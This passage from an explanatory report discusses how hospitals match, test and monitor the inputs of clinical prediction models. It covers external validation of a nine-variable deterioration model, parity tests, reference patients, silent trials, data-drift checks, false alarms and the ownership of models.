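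Each outside hospital received the names, descriptions and expected values of the nine variables, matched them to its own records and ran the same code. Most matches were simple, and the teams agreed on rules for the others, such as counting any bed angle below 20° as 15°.

Across 8,335 admissions at the 12 outside hospitals, the model's AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.84, compared with 0.80 in Michigan. Epic's deterioration score had an AUROC of only 0.66 on the Michigan patients. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was at most 4 percentage points, which is respectable but still matters when 13% to 20% of patients deteriorated.

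Kamran and colleagues credit the small number of inputs, because each hospital could find and check them all. They avoided past diagnoses, which they consider error-prone when software extracts them from codes. For that reason they think the *Development and validation of the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model*, a British study of 74,944 patients, led to a calculator that is simple at the bedside but hard to automate. In *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults*, oxygen saturation alone predicted deterioration in Covid-19 patients almost as well as the best models, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.78.

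All 13 hospitals in the Michigan study used Epic, so matching may be harder at hospitals with other record systems. Two of the inputs, the bed angle and the patient's position, depend on what nurses write down, and a new charting form could change them suddenly. In the summer of 2020, the AUROC fell below 0.6 in two of the outside groups, though there were too few patients to rule out chance.

### Accuracy, labour and remaining errors

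| Strategy | Accuracy at a new hospital | Labour | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common data model | Varies with the data each site supplies | High at first, then again whenever codes change | Wrong mappings, lost times and details, gaps, different coding habits |
| Statistical matching | Not tested on predictions | Low per code, plus expert review | Wrong matches, real differences removed |
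| Local refitting | Models trained in Boston scored 0.848, against 0.823 for PORTER | Outcome data and a new validation at each site | Later changes, lost information, unstable results at small sites |
| Records as text | 0.823 for PORTER in Boston | Little mapping, but much computing and some labelled local cases | Unclear names, missing normal ranges, changes anywhere in the record |
| Few inputs | 0.77–0.84 for M-CURES at 12 hospitals | Nine variables to match at each site | Different charting habits, and a loss of accuracy where many inputs matter |

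The strategies can't be ranked by AUROC, because the studies predicted different outcomes in different patients. The evidence for M-CURES is the most relevant to a hospital installing a finished model, since the outside hospitals ran it without fitting anything to their own data. However, both M-CURES and the text models ran on past records. In the London study of intensive care beds, the model with fewer inputs also held up better on the live feed.

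Hospitals can combine strategies. One that has already converted its data to OMOP can use the standard codes to find candidates for a model's nine inputs, check each against the specification, and adjust only the intercept once it has a few hundred cases. With 200 cases among 2,000 patients, the confidence interval for the average odds extends about 15% either way. A hospital with 15 cases a year would need more than a decade to collect that many, and by then its laboratory or record system will probably have changed.

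## Testing the inputs before and after a model goes live

A hospital has to check the inputs the live system delivers, however it matched them to its own records. It can find most input faults without knowing patients' outcomes, by comparing each value with what it should have been. It is best to start these checks before launch, when a wrong input cannot yet affect care.

### The parity test

A parity test computes every input for the same patients at the same moments through both the development and live routes, then compares the values. Breck and colleagues advise teams to log a sample of the inputs the live system uses and give each example an identifier, so that the training code can process the same example. The two sets of values should be identical. If they aren't, teams should count the inputs that differ and the number of examples in which each one differs.

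Suppose a hospital's live system scores 1,000 patients at 9:00 and saves their inputs. About a week later, when the research database includes that morning's data, an engineer runs the development code on the same patients with the prediction time set to 9:00 that day. Software then lists every input whose two values differ.

The list of differences may be long, so the team ranks them by their effect on the predicted risk. In the invented example below, every patient has a correct risk of 10%, and the hospital alerts doctors when the predicted risk reaches 15%.

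| Input | Patients whose values differ | Error in the live value | Coefficient | Risk with the live value | Average change over all 1,000 patients | Patients wrongly above 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 300 | 1 year too high | 0.03 per year | 10.3% | 0.08 points | 0 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 1 instead of 0 | 0.69 | 18.1% | 0.08 points | 10 |
| Creatinine | 40 | 1.6 mg/dL too high | 0.8 per mg/dL | 28.6% | 0.74 points | 40 |

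Age differs most often, but the error is probably only rounding and can wait. The age and diabetes faults change the average risk by the same amount, but the diabetes fault causes ten false alerts and the age fault causes none, so the number of patients who cross the threshold is the best guide to what to repair first. If the model is not a simple sum, the team can replace one input at a time and rerun the model, as the Michigan researchers did with groups of inputs.

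The team then traces each difference to its cause. Engineers can fix a wrong mapping or a rounding rule, but if the difference comes from nurses entering values late, the developers have to refit the model using only the values that were available at the time of prediction.

If a fault affects 1% of patients, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. Because software does the comparison, checking thousands of patients takes little extra work. The hospital should also sample each laboratory and site separately, because a fault at a small clinic may affect very few patients overall.

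*Operationalizing a real-time scoring model to predict fall risk among older adults* describes a less direct check. Before connecting their model to an emergency department's live records, the developers rewrote each input's query to run on the hospital's reporting database. The model's AUROC with these queries was 0.69, slightly lower than on the research data, and they considered this acceptable. An AUROC can't show which rewritten queries returned different values, if any did.

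### Reference patients

A parity test misses any fault that affects the training and live inputs in the same way. Breck and colleagues warn that errors in the code for inputs can be almost impossible to detect once they are in both the training and the test data. One Google team they interviewed discovered that the thousand-line file that created all its inputs had no tests.

Reference patients, a few dozen records for which a clinician has worked out every input by hand, help with this problem. The 70-year-old man with four creatinine results in the specification example would be a good choice, because his input at 9:00 on Wednesday must be 2.4 mg/dL and his risk 25%. Others could include a dialysis patient with a creatinine of 12 mg/dL and patients with a result without a unit, a cancelled drug order, or a diagnosis under a retired code.

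Staff should enter these invented patients through the ordinary screens of a test copy of the record system, so that the data pass through the same steps as real data. They also need to enter new invented patients regularly. In the Boston amiodarone case, a patient entered after the code changed would have failed the test immediately, but one created earlier would have passed for years because patients already on the drug kept the old code.

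When the specification changes, somebody has to work out the expected values again by hand, because copying the program's new output into the list of correct answers would make the test pass even if that output were wrong. Breck and colleagues describe the temptation to do the same in tests that compare a partly trained model with saved results.

### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the model runs on live data but clinicians don't see its output. Corbin and colleagues use such trials to check that the data connections work and that the developers didn't wrongly exclude some kinds of patients from the training data. They recommend basing the final launch decision on the model's performance in the silent trial instead of its performance on past data.

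A trial needs far less time to test the inputs than to test the predictions. The three-week London trial by Hunter and colleagues used the same daily database update as the finished system would. It was long enough to measure the completeness of a half-empty field to within about 4 percentage points, but too short to judge the bed forecasts precisely. A hospital could therefore spend the first weeks of a trial finding and fixing input faults before it starts measuring accuracy.

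Silent trials have found several faults of this kind. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* describes a Danish model that uses 84 variables to predict infection or treatment within two years of a diagnosis of chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer. When the team connected the model to the health record and tested it on 1,480 patients, key variables were missing more often than expected.

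*Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (Kim, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) describes a live trial at Stanford of a model that predicts whether a genetic test for blood cancers will find a harmful mutation. The team had mapped the inputs carefully, but the live values were still distributed differently from the past ones. During the study, an update to the record system changed the names of medications, and the laboratory added genes to the test, which could change the outcome that the model predicts. The AUROC was 0.77 on live data and 0.76 on past data. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model was robust, but the confidence interval for the live figure runs from 0.66 to 0.87, so a substantial drop in performance is possible.

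Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) announces a review that found no formal guidelines for silent trials and wide variation in how researchers conduct them. Some trials used measures with no clinical value, and others reported the bare minimum. The announcement does not include the number of trials that examined the inputs. Among the silent trials at Michigan, Stanford and London, only Michigan's compared each input for the same patients by both routes.

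### Automatic checks after launch

A model that passes its tests before going live can fail a month later because a laboratory changes its equipment. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argue that errors in the input data can cancel any benefit from a better algorithm. They want engineers to treat data as equal in importance to the algorithm, which in practice means checking every batch automatically.

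| Check | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Schema (a list of what each field must contain) | Every creatinine result has a number, a unit, a code and a release time | Wrong values in the right format |
| Unit rule | The unit matches the one confirmed with that laboratory | A wrong unit under the right label |
| Plausible range | Creatinine from 0.1 to 30 mg/dL | Smaller errors, such as a doubled value |
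| Rate of unmapped codes | Share of incoming codes that are in no mapping table | Codes mapped to the wrong concept |
| Rate of missing values | Share of patients who receive the default creatinine | Missing diagnoses, which the model reads as "no" |
| Distribution | This month's values compared with last month's | Faults that affect few patients |

Breck and colleagues suggest writing down the expected values before looking at the data. Limits based on data that already contain a fault may be wide enough to let it through.

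Software has to count unmapped codes in the raw feed before it selects the codes in the model's value sets. The new code for amiodarone in Boston would have appeared in such a count on its first day, but the selection would have removed it from any later count.

The hospital also has to decide what happens when too many inputs are missing. Corbin and colleagues found that their models performed better when more inputs were available, and they suggest setting a limit on missing inputs, beyond which the model gives no prediction. If a whole feed failed, the limit would also stop most predictions, so somebody would notice the failure.

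### A fault hidden by the averages

How well a check detects a unit fault depends heavily on the statistic it uses, as two invented examples show. Each month a hospital group receives 1,000 creatinine results, with a mean of 1.0 mg/dL, and 1,000 albumin-creatinine ratios, with a median of 60 mg/g. The logarithms of both are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for creatinine and 1.5 for the ratio, which varies much more between patients. Then 5% of the creatinine results start to arrive in µmol/L, and 5% of the ratios in mg/mmol.

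| | Creatinine, 5% in µmol/L | Albumin-creatinine ratio, 5% in mg/mmol |
|---|---|---|
| Error in each affected value | 88.4 times too high | 8.84 times too low |
| Mean | Rises from 1.0 to 5.4 | Falls by 4% |
| Median | Rises by 3% | Falls by 8% |
| Affected results outside the plausible range | Practically all 50 | About 5 of 50, with limits of 1 to 10,000 mg/g |

The creatinine fault is easy to find with the mean or the range check, though a hospital that tracked only the median would probably miss it. The ratio fault is much harder to detect. A few patients have very high ratios, so the monthly mean typically varies by about 9% by chance, and a 4% fall is not evidence of a fault. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on 1,000 results detects a gap of about 0.043 or more, but this fault produces a gap of only 0.027.

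Averaging the logarithms of the ratios works somewhat better. The fault lowers that average by 0.11, which is 2.3 times its usual chance variation. Many monitoring systems raise an alert only when a deviation reaches three times the usual chance variation, because smaller deviations occur too often by chance.

Meanwhile, 50 patients a month get a kidney failure risk that is much too low, like the man in the earlier example who got 13.6% instead of 32.2%.

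Suppose the group uses 20 laboratories, each with 50 results a month, and only one has changed its unit. That laboratory's median falls from 60 to about 7, and the average logarithm of its results drops by 2.18, about ten times the chance variation for 50 results. The fault is obvious when the results are sorted by laboratory, even though the data for the whole group looked normal.

Each laboratory's results have to be compared with its own past results, because a kidney clinic's patients normally have higher ratios than a family doctor's. This comparison will miss a laboratory that has used the other unit since the model was launched, because its figures won't have changed. Only a parity test or a call to the laboratory would reveal that fault. Sorting only by laboratory fails if the 50 wrong results come from one model of analyser that all 20 laboratories use, so the software should also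 sort results by analyser, test code and clinic.

### The children's hospital study

Researchers at a children's hospital in California tested whether comparing distributions can warn of a failing model before outcomes are known. Their model, described in *Monitoring Approaches for a Pediatric Chronic Kidney Disease Machine Learning Model* (Morse, Brown and colleagues, 2022), estimates a child's risk of chronic kidney disease 3 to 12 months after a hospital stay. It is a logistic regression with 75 inputs derived from 11 items in the record. They developed it on 4,879 admissions from 2014 to 2018 and ran it silently on 1,270 admissions in 2019.

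They compared the two groups of admissions with three methods that don't need outcomes:

- The standardised mean difference is the difference between the two averages of an input, divided by its standard deviation. It was statistically significant for 66 of the 75 inputs.
- A membership model tries to guess from the inputs which group an admission belongs to. Its AUROC was 0.71.
- The third method compares the predicted risks. The largest gap between the two distributions was 0.13, which was also significant.

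The model's AUROC on the silent run was not available until October 2020, when the outcomes were known. It was 0.63, compared with 0.76 on past data. Morse and colleagues conclude that the three methods could give early warning. In this case, they could have given it a year earlier, in October 2019.

The study supports this only weakly. All three methods flagged one model that did get worse, so the study can't show how often they flag a model that still works. With groups this large, a difference of only about 0.06 standard deviations is statistically significant. Of the 66 inputs, 55 describe acute kidney injury or changes in kidney function during the stay, so they shouldn't be counted as 66 separate warnings. Only 19% of the children in the silent run had such an injury, compared with 38% in the development data, and this difference would affect nearly all of those 55 inputs.

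Morse and colleagues suggest that better prevention may partly explain the fall in kidney injuries. Their selection of patients is another likely cause. The development data included only children who had at least two creatinine tests in the months after discharge. According to the paper, the silent run used the same criteria, but 890 of its 1,270 admissions had too little follow-up data to determine the outcome. A live system can't select children by tests they haven't had yet. Doctors probably order more tests for children with damaged kidneys, so the developers had probably trained the model on sicker children than those it would be used for. Corbin and colleagues warn of this kind of selection problem. All three methods detected the difference, but none could show whether it came from the patients, the selection or a faulty input.

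### Seven hospitals in Toronto

A larger study in Toronto shows that such alarms can be useful when the patients really change. The researchers built a model that predicts every 24 hours whether a patient will die in hospital within the next two weeks. They used 109,802 stays on the general medical wards of seven hospitals. To look for changes without using outcome data, they tested whether the distribution of the model's output differed between two groups of patients.

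Some changes mattered in only one direction. A model trained in community hospitals did worse in academic ones, but one trained in academic hospitals worked well in community hospitals. Accuracy also dropped when the researchers trained on daytime admissions and tested on night-time ones. For patients aged 45 to 64, the test raised an alarm although the AUROC had not fallen.

The researchers also simulated monitoring with a moving 14-day window over a period that included the first months of the pandemic. Retraining the model whenever the test raised an alarm gave better results than retraining on a fixed schedule or leaving the model alone. The test worked best with 1,000 patients and a significance threshold of 0.01. A hospital that admits 20 such patients a day would need 50 days to collect that many.

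Automatic retraining is appropriate when the patient population has changed, but after an input fault it has the same drawbacks as local refitting. A hospital should therefore run the parity test after every alarm and retrain only if the inputs match.

### Why outcomes are slow and misleading

The outcomes needed to test a live model arrive late and are often incomplete. After waiting a year, Morse and colleagues could determine the outcome for only 380 of the 1,270 admissions, and only 20 of those children had chronic kidney disease. With so few cases, the AUROC of 0.63 is uncertain by roughly 0.13 either way. The 380 are also unlikely to be typical, since sicker children have more follow-up tests.

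Treatment can make a correct model look wrong. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of deteriorating without treatment, and its alerts lead to treatment that halves the risk. Twenty patients deteriorate instead of 40, so the model appears to overestimate risk twofold. An input fault that doubled every predicted risk would produce the same figures. If the hospital responds by halving the predictions, similar patients will get a predicted risk of 20%, which may be too low to trigger the treatment they need.

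DEPLOYR can withhold predictions at random, which avoids this bias because the untreated patients show the original risk. But if the hospital withholds one alert in ten, only ten of these 100 patients provide that information, and doctors may reasonably object to withholding warnings about high-risk patients.

A hospital that checks outcomes can also miss a problem if it uses only the AUROC. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) followed models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury over several years at two German hospitals, with about 370,000 cases. No model's AUROC changed significantly from year to year, but calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis. The researchers judged that the shift would not have affected clinical decisions. They also checked the source data each year for the number of cases, how common each condition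 was and which inputs were available. Through these checks they found that the rates of the conditions varied between years because of mislabelled cases, so they chose their training years to allow for this.

Despite these limits, publications on monitoring mention performance measures such as the AUROC more often than other measures, according to the review *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*. The review found 39 sources, about a third of them opinion pieces or narrative reviews and another third simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it contained little advice on which measures to use.

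A quicker alternative is to have a clinician check the logged inputs against the charts of perhaps 50 patients a month. Breck and colleagues recommend a similar check for Google's products, in which people label a sample of logged examples by hand. If a fault affects 5% of patients, a sample of 50 charts would have a 92% chance of including at least one case.

### False alarms and ownership

Automatic checks produce more false alarms as the number of checks grows. Suppose a model has 30 inputs and the hospital runs four statistical checks a day on each. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, staff will get an average of 36 false alarms in a 30-day month. With one real fault a month, only about 3% of the alarms would be real, and staff would soon stop reading them. TPP feared the same would happen with entry checks in GP software.

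Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, worked on this problem at a large technology company. On average, the share of alarms that were real was 2.1 times as high with their method as with an earlier one. The same improvement in the hospital example would raise that share from about 3% to 6%, so a better method alone wouldn't be enough.

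An unknown unit or an unlisted code is a definite error and should stop the affected scores immediately. A shift in an average may be due to chance, so it can wait for a weekly review unless it is very large. Software should also group alarms that have a common source. In the children's hospital, the 55 alarms about kidney injury could have been combined into one message.

Someone has to receive these messages and be able to act on them. Breck and colleagues found that several Google teams relied on the larger service that supplied their data to notice problems, while others relied on the larger system that used their output. Hospitals can easily make the same mistake, because the laboratory, the IT department and the model's developer each control part of the data path. Laboratory staff may see nothing wrong with a change of unit, since their own reports are still correct.

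The hospital therefore needs a named owner for each model, and the two people named in the creatinine specification could share this job. The laboratory has to know that the model uses its results, and it has to announce changes in advance. Breck and colleagues advise teams to follow the announcements of every system they depend on, because an update can change what an input means without producing strange values. The developer can help investigate but usually can't see the hospital's feed.

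The owner also needs the authority to switch the model off. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found only 18 studies on how clinical AI performs and is overseen after development. In these studies, monitoring was more useful when the hospital had decided in advance who would respond and how. Google's teams can often return to an earlier version of a model, but this doesn't fix a faulty input if both versions read the same feed. The owner has to stop the scores, tell the doctors who use them and find the patients who received wrong ones.

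To find patients misclassified because of a faulty input, the model's owner needs a log of the model's inputs and predictions, like the one at the German hospitals that Sun and colleagues studied. The owner can then correct the input, recalculate each patient's risk and give doctors a list of everyone whose score was on the wrong side of the threshold. TPP's lists after the QRISK2 fault could not isolate the effect of the fault in this way.
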